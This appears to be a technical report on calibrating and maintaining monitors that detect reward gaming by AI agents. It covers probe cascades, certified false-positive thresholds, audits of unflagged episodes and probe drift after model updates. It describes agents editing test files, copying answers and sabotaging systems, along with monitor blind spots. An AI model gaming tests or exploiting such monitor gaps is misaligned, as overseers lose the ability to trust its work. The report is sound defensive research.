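In one case, the probe scored a scan report on an injured wrist 0.05, which was correct because the dataset labelled the report low-stakes. But that score was close enough to the median to count as uncertain, so the cascade sent the report to a larger language model, which wrongly scored it near 1. In another case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe classified the request as low-stakes with high confidence, so the cascade never sent it to the larger model, which would have scored it correctly.

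To avoid both mistakes, the method estimates how much a second opinion would improve the score. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the *delegation value* is

$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x)$$

Each term is the probability that a detector assigns to the correct label, and the expert is the expensive detector. For the wrist report, the probe assigned the correct label a probability of about 0.95 and the expert assigned it almost 0, so $v$ was about −0.95. For the question about the car, $v$ was close to +1.

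Nobody can compute $v$ for a new input, because that would require the correct label and the expert's answer. Pona and colleagues therefore ran both detectors on labelled examples, computed $v$ for each one, and trained a second probe to predict $v$ from the same activations. This *delegation-value probe* takes almost no compute to run. The cascade calls the expert whenever the predicted value exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, and the expert's score replaces the first probe's. The cascade can process each input as it arrives, whereas the median rule needs a whole batch.

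The method sets the threshold in two steps, using held-out data. It first tries 100 candidate values on one part of the data and discards any candidate that another one beats on both performance and number of expert calls. It then tests the remaining candidates on fresh data, from strictest to most lenient, to check whether each would keep expert calls within the budget, and stops at the first one that fails. It selects the passing candidate that performed best on the first part of the data.

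In the experiments, the method guaranteed at least a 90% chance that the calibration data would produce a threshold that kept the true share of expert calls within the budget. Over 500 random splits with a budget of 30%, the share on new data exceeded the budget in only 3% to 4% of them. The guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration data. Checking the budget only requires counting expert calls, so a laboratory could do that part with unlabelled episodes.

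With a budget of 35% and a strong expert, Gemma-3-27B, the method beat the median rule of McKenzie and colleagues by 4.0 points in AUROC and 2.8 points in accuracy. The gains were almost the same, 3.8 and 2.8 points, when Pona and colleagues kept the older method's batches and fixed quota but ranked inputs by predicted delegation value. Part of the gain may come from how the methods combine scores, because the new one replaces the probe's score with the expert's and the older one averages the two. But when both methods combined scores the same way, the new ranking kept an advantage at low to moderate budgets, even though the delegation-value probe's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true values.

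They also tried a 1-billion-parameter expert that was worse than the probe overall. At the same budget, the gains were 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. The method was allowed to call this expert on 80% of inputs but called it on about 35%, because further calls made the results worse. The median rule called it on the full 80%.

The method can also guarantee accuracy instead of the number of expert calls. With an accuracy target of 80%, it fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when the threshold was simply chosen to meet the target on the calibration data. But the safer method found no acceptable threshold in about a third of trials, and when it did find one, it called the expert on 45% of inputs instead of 21%.

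These results come from test sets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes requests. An accuracy guarantee would be worthless if only 1% of episodes were gamed, because a detector that never flagged anything would already be 99% accurate. The delegation value also weights every correction equally. For the laboratory, catching a gamed episode is worth \$1,950 after the cost of review, and clearing an honest one saves \$50. A delegation-value probe for rare gaming would have to give corrections to gamed episodes about 39 times as much weight, and its training data would need enough gamed episodes for that weighting to work.

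A cascade that decides about inputs as they arrive can also monitor an episode while it is still running, but its first detector may then raise the alarm too early. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on coding agents that stole data or damaged systems, rather than gaming a reward. A detector with 847 fixed rules had a recall of 86%, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still behaving properly. A text monitor run at that point would find nothing wrong and clear the episode. The cascade would therefore have to keep scoring the episode after every cleared alarm, which reduces the savings.

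### Evidence from reward gaming itself

The closest studies of reward gaming each test only part of such a cascade. Quan and colleagues used one language model to select passages instead of whole episodes, by quoting the most suspicious parts of a transcript, and a second model to score only those quotations. When Qwen 3.5 Flash did both jobs, its AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.977 when it read the full transcripts. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the quotations and Qwen scored them, the AUROC fell to 0.879. Here too, the cheap first stage limited a good second stage, because Qwen had no access to what GPT-5 Nano left out.

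In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) built a detector that needs no access to activations and could serve as a first stage. It is a small language model with 14 million parameters that reads the transcript. They trained it on a laptop in 15 hours and tested it on agents working on command-line tasks. On the same 442 episodes, its AUROC was 0.965, compared with 0.951 for GPT-5.4. At an FPR of 5%, it caught 91% of gamed episodes, while GPT-5.4 caught 71%. By a rough estimate, it cost about a ten-thousandth as much per episode as GPT-5.4.

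The small model's success is probably partly due to the dataset. The gamed episodes came from agents instructed to cheat, and a language model then rewrote their messages to remove references to cheating. According to the dataset's description, the honest episodes weren't rewritten this way, so the small model may have learned to recognise rewritten prose. It certainly depended on the agents' messages, because when Belenky and colleagues trained a new version on transcripts without them, the AUROC was 0.76, and recall at an FPR of 5% was 23%.

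Belenky and colleagues didn't run the small model and GPT-5.4 in sequence, but they did test whether the two relied on the same evidence. When they deleted the step in each transcript that mattered most to the small model, GPT-5.4's AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.939. Deleting a random step lowered it to 0.943. When they deleted five steps, it made no difference how they chose them. They conclude that both detectors use the same signal, but the gap between 0.939 and 0.943 is too small to establish this. If they are right, a cascade of the two would save computing but add little precision, as in the example with shared errors.

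Another result suggests that the two detectors make some different errors. GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to honest episodes in which the agent had been told to cheat but didn't. The small model had seen such episodes in training, and its AUROC was still 0.947 when the test included them. A small first-stage model that has learned which honest episodes mislead the text monitor could remove them before the monitor reads them, saving both computing and reviewers' time.

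In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward gaming in programming, the expensive second stage is a human reviewer. Language models judge each solution, while other checks look for edited test files and run held-out tests. If any of these flags a solution, the reviewer decides. The more thorough version uses five language-model judges. This design improves recall because gaming has to get past every check to escape review, but each check can add false alarms. If each of five judges wrongly flagged a different 1% of honest episodes, the invented laboratory's reviewers would receive 4,950 false flags a week.

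## Setting a threshold from a limited calibration sample

The calculations so far assumed that the laboratory knew its detector's FPR at every threshold. In practice, it must estimate the FPR from a sample of honest episodes, which is usually small because someone must confirm that each episode is honest. At \$50 a review, checking 1,000 episodes costs \$50,000. With a small sample, the true FPR can easily be higher than intended, but the laboratory can limit how often that happens.

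The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the unit that a flag applies to, normally a whole episode, and give each unit one score.
2. Hold back a random sample of honest episodes that played no part in training the detector or choosing its settings. They should be independent, so twenty attempts at one task don't count as twenty episodes.
3. Score the sample with the finished detector and rank the scores from highest to lowest.
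4. Place the threshold at one of these scores. The right rank depends on the sample size, the target FPR and the accepted risk of missing the target. Flag only episodes that score strictly above the threshold, which keeps the guarantee valid when scores tie.
5. Test the threshold once on fresh episodes. If the laboratory adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, those episodes have become calibration data and it needs new ones for the test.

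### Why the obvious threshold misses its target

Suppose the laboratory has 100 honest episodes and wants an FPR of 5%. It could set the threshold at the sixth-highest score, which exactly five episodes exceed. That score varies from sample to sample, so the true FPR does too, and it is above 5% for about 62% of possible samples.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show the problem in a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 negative cases, and for each one chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured FPR at or below 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the measured FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

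Their solution is to choose a stricter rank and calculate how often it fails. Write $\alpha$ for the target FPR and $m$ for the number of honest calibration episodes. Let $t$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all honest episodes exceed. Nobody knows $t$, but any threshold at or above it meets the target. The $r$-th highest calibration score falls below $t$ only if fewer than $r$ of the $m$ scores are above $t$. Each score has an independent chance $\alpha$ of being above $t$, so the number above it follows a binomial distribution, and

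$$P(\text{FPR} > \alpha) = \sum_{i=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{i}\, \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{m-i}$$

The laboratory picks the largest $r$ that keeps this probability at or below $\delta$, the accepted chance of missing the target. With 100 episodes and $\delta = 5\%$, $r$ is 2, so the threshold is the second-highest score and the chance of missing the target is 3.7%. The formula holds for any detector and any distribution of scores. Tied scores can only lower the chance of missing the target.

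This approach is called *Neyman–Pearson classification*. It keeps the rate of one kind of error below a limit with high probability, then makes the other kind as rare as possible.

### How many honest episodes it takes

The strictest available threshold is the highest calibration score, which corresponds to $r = 1$. Its chance of missing the target is $(1-\alpha)^m$, the chance that none of the $m$ scores is above $t$. Setting this to at most $\delta$ gives the smallest sample that can certify a threshold:

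$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| Target FPR | Honest episodes needed at $\delta = 5\%$ | Cost at \$50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | \$2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | \$14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | \$149,750 |

For small targets this is close to $3/\alpha$. (Tong and colleagues swap two of their examples. The formula gives 29 for a target of 10% with $\delta = 5\%$, and 45 for a target of 5% with $\delta = 10\%$.) When 1 episode in 1,000 is gamed, the laboratory needs an FPR of about 0.09% for half its flags to be correct. Certifying that FPR would take about 3,300 honest episodes, or nearly seven weeks for reviewers who read 500 a week.

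A sample of the minimum size gives a valid threshold, but usually one that is much too strict. The next table shows how much this reduces recall for a 5% target, using the bell curves from the earlier calculations. Half of all samples would give a lower true FPR and lower recall than the values shown.

| Honest episodes | Threshold | Median true FPR | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 1.2% | 75% |
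| 100 | 2nd highest | 1.7% | 79% |
| 300 | 9th highest | 2.9% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 88% |

If the laboratory knew the scores of all honest episodes, it could set the threshold to give a false positive rate of exactly 5% and catch 90% of gaming episodes. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few hundred calibration episodes.

The same formula gives a guarantee on recall if the laboratory ranks gamed episodes instead. To be 95% sure of catching at least 90% of gaming, it needs 29 gamed episodes and has to flag everything that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. At a base rate of 1%, it would have to review about 2,900 random episodes to find that many, which is much more work than finding 59 honest ones. Tong and colleagues had the same difficulty with data on the onset of state-led mass killings, where the serious error is to miss one. There were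 only 60 onsets in 6,365 observations, and they used half of the onsets to train the classifier. They suggest that 20% might be a suitable limit on the share of missed onsets.

### Guarantees on averages and on other error rates

Some laboratories may be satisfied if the FPR is right on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for any error that can only shrink as the threshold becomes more cautious. For the FPR, if $k$ calibration episodes score above the threshold, the rule requires

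$$\frac{k+1}{m+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next honest episode as a false positive. With 100 episodes and a 5% target, $k$ can be at most 4, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee is an average over both the calibration sample and the new case. A large share of individual calibration samples can therefore give a false-positive rate above the target.

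| Rule, with 100 honest episodes | Threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that true FPR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentile | 6th highest | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 5th highest | 5.0% | 44% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The average guarantee suits a laboratory that recalibrates often, because the high and low FPRs partly cancel over many thresholds. It also needs less data, with minimum samples of 19, 99 and 999 for the three targets in the earlier table. A laboratory that will use one threshold for months gets no such averaging, so it should prefer the stricter rule. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid conformal method of this kind while keeping the limit on expected loss. It still assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*,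 meaning that their order carries no information.

Other goals need a more general test, such as the one in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and it accepts the threshold only if the calibration results would be unlikely under that hypothesis. For example, if one of 100 honest episodes scores above a threshold, the threshold passes for an FPR limit of 5%, because a true FPR of 5% or more would produce so few false positives at most 3.7% of the time.

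Testing many candidate thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, even a threshold with no false positives would then need 149 honest episodes instead of 59. An alternative that needs no correction is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. Pona and colleagues used this ordered test to keep their cascade within its budget of expert calls.

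*Learn then Test* can also limit several error rates at once, or an error rate that can either rise or fall as the threshold increases, such as the share of flags that are wrong. Limiting that share requires a calibration sample with the same mix of gamed and honest episodes as live traffic, whereas limiting the FPR requires only honest episodes. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

### Repeated checks within one episode

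False alarms accumulate over repeated checks of an episode, as they do over its tokens. If each check has an FPR of $p$ and the $n$ checks are independent, the share of honest episodes with at least one alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each check has a 5% chance of flagging an honest episode, five checks flag 23% of honest episodes, ten flag 40% and twenty flag 64%. The invented laboratory's text monitor makes twenty checks if it reads a 200-message episode after every tenth message, so a threshold that looked acceptable for a single reading would flag most honest episodes.

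Checks within one episode are rarely independent, because each reading includes much of the same text. Whatever the dependence, the share of honest episodes flagged lies between

$$p \quad \text{and} \quad \min(1,\, np)$$

If ten checks each have a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the combined FPR, counting an alarm from any check, can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% when all the checks raise false alarms on the same episodes, and 50% when no two checks ever do. Measuring the FPR of single checks more precisely wouldn't narrow this range.

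The laboratory could guarantee an episode-level FPR of 5% by limiting each of twenty checks to 0.25%, but certifying that rate would take about 1,200 independent readings. Calibrating on the highest score from each honest episode is much easier. These maxima already reflect the dependence between checks, and 59 episodes are enough. However, 1,000 readings from 50 episodes count as only 50 units, which is too few to certify a 5% target.

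Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated one threshold in this way for monitors that check a model's output step by step. They tested it on wrong solutions to maths problems and on harmful responses, but not on reward gaming. Both the conformal rule and a high-probability rule met their guarantees on false alarms. On the maths problems, the conformal rule caught more wrong solutions, as expected from its more lenient threshold. Both rules raised alarms about halfway through a wrong solution, earlier than a more complex method that models the scores separately at every step.

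A single threshold also doesn't account for any tendency of scores to rise during an episode. The laboratory could instead set separate thresholds for four length ranges. If it accepts a 5% chance that at least one of them misses a 5% target, it could allow each range a 1.25% chance. It would then need 86 honest episodes per range, or 344 in total.

### Certified thresholds in four real settings

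Gao's 2026 audit is the most thorough test of certified thresholds for activation probes, but none of its four settings involves reward gaming. The detectors' tasks were to recognise high-stakes requests and to predict whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out an instruction injected into a tool's output, and whether an agent using a web application would fail. In each setting, Gao set thresholds to limit the FPR to 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, then measured the results on separate test data. The next table gives the results for detectors that combined activations with information from the visible text. The calibration units are cases without the behaviour being detected.

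| Setting | Calibration units | AUROC | 5% target: actual FPR, recall | 10% target: actual FPR, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Injected instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 0.0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| Web-agent failures | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had required a recall of at least 80% at both targets, and no setting reached it. The reasons differ and call for different remedies.

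The web-agent setting had only 23 calibration units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% target, so the rule set no threshold and the detector flagged nothing. Its measured FPR was therefore zero, which Gao rightly does not count as a success. Too little data also partly explains the result for high-stakes requests. With 69 units, the threshold for a 5% target had to be the highest calibration score, and only 0.7% of the test cases without high stakes exceeded it. The more lenient threshold for the 10% target caught 74% of high-stakes requests and still had an FPR of only 2.3%. The detector could therefore probably catch at least 74% at a true FPR of 5%, so the 64% it caught at the 5% target understates its performance. More calibration data would fix this without any change to the detector.

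**Overlapping scores.** For refusals, 372 units were plenty. Gao also tried a threshold without the confidence guarantee for the probe that used activations alone, and at the 5% target its recall rose only from 72% to 75%. Most of the missed refusals simply scored no higher than ordinary requests, so more calibration data would barely help. (About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, but removing them changed the results little.)

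The remedy is a better detector, but AUROC may be a poor guide to choosing one. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the refusal probe to optimize its ranking only at FPRs up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a target FPR of 10%, recall rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at a 5% FPR did much worse than the original, with a recall of 57%. Schirmer and colleagues show more clearly how much the choice of score matters. At a target FPR of 30%, a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a score based on the solving model's own confidence caught about half.

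The injection probe reached an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases, because of both overlap and a change of unit. The AUROC compared single attempts, while the threshold applied to cases with ten attempts each, and a safe case raised a false alarm if any of its safe attempts did. When Gao used only the first attempt in each case and recalibrated, the text-based detector caught 36% of positive cases at the 5% target, compared with 5% for ten attempts. The 36% figure is based on only 14 positive cases, but the gap is a good reason to choose the unit before calibrating. The ten-attempt test also had slightly fewer positive cases than the 40 Gao required.

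A threshold can miss its target FPR if the test cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. At the 10% target for injected instructions, the activation probe had an actual FPR of 18.7% and the combined detector had 20.0%. The probe's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so if the distribution had stayed the same, it should have flagged about four of the 75 safe test cases. It flagged 14. The chance of flagging at least that many would have been about 0.2%, even allowing for an unlucky calibration sample. The calibration and test cases used different user tasks, which may explain the difference, though the count alone doesn't establish the cause. If so, the laboratory would need calibration data from the new tasks, and more data from the old ones wouldn't help. Updates to the watched model can cause the same problem.

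An overall FPR can also hide large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% target, the text-based detector flagged 2 of the 75 safe injection cases, or 2.7%. Both were among the 14 cases set in Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the rate there was 14%. With so few cases, chance could explain much of that gap. But a guarantee on the FPR across all honest episodes still allows a much higher rate among some of them, such as honest failures. A laboratory that wants to limit false positives among honest failures has to calibrate on them separately.

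### Gamed episodes labelled honest

All of these guarantees depend on the calibration episodes being honest. Treating an unlabelled random sample as honest can set the threshold too high, even though 99% of the laboratory's episodes are honest, because the gamed episodes in the sample tend to have the highest scores, and the highest scores determine the threshold.

Suppose the laboratory wants an FPR of 1% and sets the threshold so that 1% of a large unlabelled sample exceeds it. With the bell curves, more than half of the episodes above that threshold are gamed. The true FPR is only 0.4%, and recall is 61% instead of the 73% a clean sample would give. At a target of 5%, the same contamination lowers recall only from 90% to 88%. Contamination therefore matters most when the share of gamed episodes is close to or above the target FPR.

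Gamed episodes in an unlabelled calibration sample reduce recall most when the sample is small. In a sample of 299 episodes, about three would be gamed, and the certified threshold for a 1% target is the highest score in the sample. A new gamed episode has only a one in four chance of scoring higher than all three, so average recall would be at most 25%. A clean sample of the same size would give an average recall of about 50%.

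Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derive a limit on the average FPR for the conformal rule. With $n_0$ honest episodes, $n_1$ gamed ones labelled honest, and $u$ for the expected share of those gamed episodes that score at or below the threshold,

$$\text{average FPR} \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-u)$$

For 1,000 episodes, of which 10 are gamed, a target of 1% and $u = 0.39$, this gives a limit of 0.4%, in line with the bell-curve result. If the detector missed all the mislabelled episodes, $u$ would be 1 and the limit would be about 1.01%, slightly above the target. Mislabelled gaming can therefore make the threshold far too strict, but only slightly too lenient.

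A laboratory might try to clean the sample by deleting the highest-scoring episodes, but this would remove honest episodes too. If it deleted the top 10 of its 1,000 episodes without checking them, about four of those deleted would be honest, and a threshold set on the rest would have a true FPR of about 1.25% instead of 1%. Reviewers who mistake honest failures for gaming cause the same problem, because the episodes they remove from the honest sample probably have unusually high scores.

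Bashari and colleagues recommend spending a limited labelling budget on the highest-scoring calibration episodes and removing only those that reviewers confirm as outliers. In the example, checking the top 50 would find about nine of the 10 gamed episodes and cost \$2,500 instead of \$50,000. The remaining one would have a low score and do little harm. This is the best use of a small labelling budget, as long as reviewers can recognise gaming.

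If relabelling is impossible, the laboratory can correct for an assumed amount of contamination. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 15% of the cases labelled negative are really positive. A threshold meant for an FPR of 5% then has a true FPR of about 0.6%, and recall is 30% instead of 64%. The paper's method estimates the gap between the apparent and true FPR from the mislabelled data and lowers the threshold accordingly.

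The correction needs an estimate of the contamination that is no higher than the true value. Even an estimate that is right on average will often be too high and push the threshold too low. The method also assumes that mislabelled cases look like other positive cases. This is doubtful for reward gaming, because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle gaming, which may also get low scores. If it does, the correction will lower the threshold too far.

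### When a probability is needed instead

People also call a score "calibrated" when it works as a probability, so that 30% of the episodes that score 0.3 are gamed. A controlled FPR is a different property that depends only on how honest episodes rank, so multiplying every score and the threshold by ten wouldn't change it. A detector can therefore have a certified FPR even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Calibrated probabilities don't guarantee a controlled FPR either, because they don't limit how many honest episodes score above a threshold such as 0.5.

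A laboratory needs to control the false positive rate when a flag itself harms honest work. It needs probabilities to weigh the cost of a review against the value of catching reward gaming, or to rank episodes by expected loss. If it only has to fill 500 review slots with episodes of similar stakes, a good ranking is enough.

Probabilities are harder to maintain because they change with the base rate. If gaming becomes ten times rarer, an episode that had a 2.5% chance of being gamed now has about a 0.25% chance. Checking the probabilities also takes many labels. Of 1,000 episodes that score about 2.5%, roughly 25 should be gamed, but chance alone could easily produce 15 or 35. After spending \$50,000 to review them, the laboratory would know only that the true rate is probably between about 1.5% and 3.5%.

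## When the model changes or is trained against the detector

A threshold stays valid only while new episodes resemble the ones used to set it. Laboratories release new versions of their models and add new tasks, and some penalise flagged episodes during training, so the model is trained partly on the detector's mistakes. Any of these changes can lower recall without anyone noticing, because reviewers mostly read what the detector flags.

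### Verdicts only on flagged episodes

Each week the invented laboratory's detector catches 900 gamed episodes and misses another 100 among the 94,150 it doesn't flag. Reviewers can estimate the 900 from the flags they read. They can't estimate the 100 this way, because the review queue contains only flagged episodes and would look the same if the detector had missed 10,000. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the detector's decisions determine which episodes get a verdict.

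Retraining the detector on those verdicts tends to preserve its blind spots. Suppose 920 of the week's gamed episodes edit the test files and 80 copy answers from an old log. The detector catches 97% of the edits but only 10% of the copied answers, so it again flags about 900 gamed episodes. Copied answers make up 8% of the gamed episodes but less than 1% of the gamed episodes that get flagged, so reviewers who read 500 random flags would see fewer than one a week on average. If developers also treat unflagged episodes as honest when they retrain, the other 72 copied answers are labeled honest. The stronger monitor that Kezendirane tested would have done even worse, since it flagged none of 25 episodes with an exploit its prompt didn't name.

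Banks have the same problem, with one advantage. As Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, describe it, investigators have time to check only a few alerts, and labels for most other payments arrive later. Meanwhile customers' habits change and so do the fraudsters' methods, an effect that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues later demonstrated on more than 75 million transactions over three years. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two classifiers, one trained on the alerts that investigators recently checked and one trained on the delayed labels. With $F$ and $D$ for their scores and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the combined score is

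$$wF + (1-w)D$$

The feedback classifier $F$ adapts quickly but learns only from payments the system flagged as suspicious. The delayed labels also cover payments that raised no alert, including frauds that cardholders reported.

Nobody reports missed cases of reward gaming, so a laboratory has to read unflagged episodes to get a substitute for the delayed labels. It could also copy the two-classifier design, which would keep the many verdicts on flagged episodes from outweighing the few on randomly chosen ones.

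### Random audits of unflagged episodes

Suppose reviewers read 300 unflagged episodes, chosen at random, and find no gaming. If a share $q$ of all unflagged episodes were gamed, the chance of finding none would be $(1-q)^{300}$, which is 5% when $q$ is about 1%. The audit therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the detector would have missed about 940 of the 94,150 unflagged episodes. If it caught 900, its recall would be 49%.

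The audit costs \$15,000 at \$50 a review. In the example, the detector misses 100 episodes, and the audit would find none of them about 73% of the time. To estimate the number of missed episodes to within about half its value, reviewers would need to find around 16 of them. That would take about 15,000 reviews, or all of the laboratory's reviewing for 30 weeks. Reviewers can pool results from several weeks only if the model and its tasks stay much the same.

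Auditing more heavily just below the threshold makes reviewers more likely to find missed gaming. With the bell curves from the earlier calculations, about 81 of the 100 missed episodes are among the 14,930 highest-scoring unflagged ones. If reviewers took 200 of their 300 episodes from this band and 100 from the rest, they would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one gamed episode, instead of 27%. To estimate the total number missed, they would then need to count each gamed episode found in the band as about 75 and each one found in the rest as about 790.

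The 100 lower-scoring episodes are still worth reading, because an exploit the detector doesn't recognise would score like honest work. The audit should also draw from every episode the model ran, including any that never reached the detector. According to Kezendirane, METR's October 2026 test of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring found that monitoring coverage can fail.

### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

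Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their solution, the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, rearranges the formula for the share of episodes that a detector flags:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flag rate} - f}{r - f}$$

The laboratory's detector flags 5.85% of episodes. With a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the estimated base rate is $(0.0585 - 0.05)/0.85$, or 1%, which matches the true rate. The estimate requires no new reviews, so the laboratory could update it every day.

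The estimate is very sensitive to the FPR. Nearly all the flags are false, so the estimate depends on the small difference between the flag rate and the FPR, which are both much larger than that difference. The next table keeps the flag rate at 5.85% and the recall at 0.90.

| Assumed FPR | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 6.0% | −0.2% |

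A calibration sample of 1,000 honest episodes gives an FPR of 5% plus or minus about 1.35 percentage points, a range that covers the whole table. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 180,000 honest episodes. A mistake about recall matters much less, since assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 would change the estimate only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

Larger errors in the FPR occur. Wong and colleagues set their deception probe for an FPR of 5%, but on programming answers its FPR was 9.6% and its recall was 51%. Applying the correction with the intended 5% would give an estimated gaming rate of 10% for a model that never gamed.

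A stricter threshold makes the correction more reliable when gaming is rare. With the bell curves, an FPR of 0.1% gives a recall of 43%, and the detector flags 0.53% of episodes, most of them gamed. If the true FPR is a tenth higher than the laboratory thinks, the estimate is off by only about 0.02 points, compared with about 0.6 points at the 5% threshold. Errors in the recall matter more at the stricter threshold, where assuming a recall of 50% would lower the estimate to 0.87%. A laboratory could therefore use one threshold to select episodes for review and a stricter one to track the base rate.

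### Updates to the watched model

A new version of a model can shift a probe's scores even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an update raises every score by half a standard deviation. The AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold now has an FPR of 12.6% and flags about 13,400 episodes a week instead of 5,850, even though gaming has not increased. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give a base rate of 10%.

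A downward shift of the same size is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. The laboratory would get about 2,370 flags a week, and 33% of them would be correct instead of 15%. But recall would fall from 90% to 78%, so the detector would miss more than twice as many episodes.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that detect harmful prompts, not reward gaming. They trained each probe on one public model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the model's successor. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests, most of which compared a base model with the instruction-following version made from it. In nine other tests, mostly on updates to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half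 in one. The two groups also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

The FPR rose most for Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, cutting recall from 74% to 37% while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A laboratory that checked only the AUROC would have missed both changes.

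The kind of training may matter too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 training steps, the FPR was off by a factor of about 1.6 for the general data and about 10 for the safety data, averaged over the layers. They did each kind of training only once, but training a model not to game might also disturb a probe for gaming more than ordinary training does.

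Other work finds that the ranking can also get worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes for harmful requests, high-stakes requests, private information and refusals on two models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Even a small fall can matter at a strict threshold. Across all updates, the high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points of recall at an FPR of 1%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that standard probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC on Qwen2.5-3B after a small amount of refusal training, and that quantisation alone did much less damage.

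Duan counted results from six layers, whereas Shire and Kim's main results use the best layer for each probe. This may partly explain why Shire and Kim's AUROCs fell less, since they saw larger falls at other layers.

### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to run stored harmless examples through the new model and choose a new threshold from their scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts and needed no new labels. In their first group of tests, this brought the average FPR back to within 2% of its target. Recall can still fall, however. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest shift, recall fell from 40% before the update to 35% at the new threshold. In the other models, it stayed close to its old value or rose.

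Duan instead ran the same texts through both versions of the model and learned a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, again without labels. This repaired the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two such mappings, one left the FPR off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the other did so in 13 of them. A laboratory that maps its activations back this way should therefore still reset the threshold.

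For reward gaming, stored examples can only partly replace new ones, because the model itself writes most of an episode, whereas a harmful prompt is the same text for every model. Running old honest transcripts through the new model shows how its activations have shifted, but not whether the detector finds the new model's own honest work more suspicious. The laboratory can run the old transcripts on the day of an update, but to test the new model's own work it needs new episodes that reviewers have confirmed as honest. It can also use those episodes to give the new threshold the high-probability guarantee from the previous section.

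### Changes in the tasks, and what to watch

A text monitor's threshold can also become outdated. Suppose 80% of honest episodes are routine coding, with an FPR of 2%, and 20% are research tasks, with an FPR of 17%. The overall FPR is 5%. If research grows to half of the work, the overall FPR rises to 9.5% without any change to the model or the detector. Longer tasks can also lower recall. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

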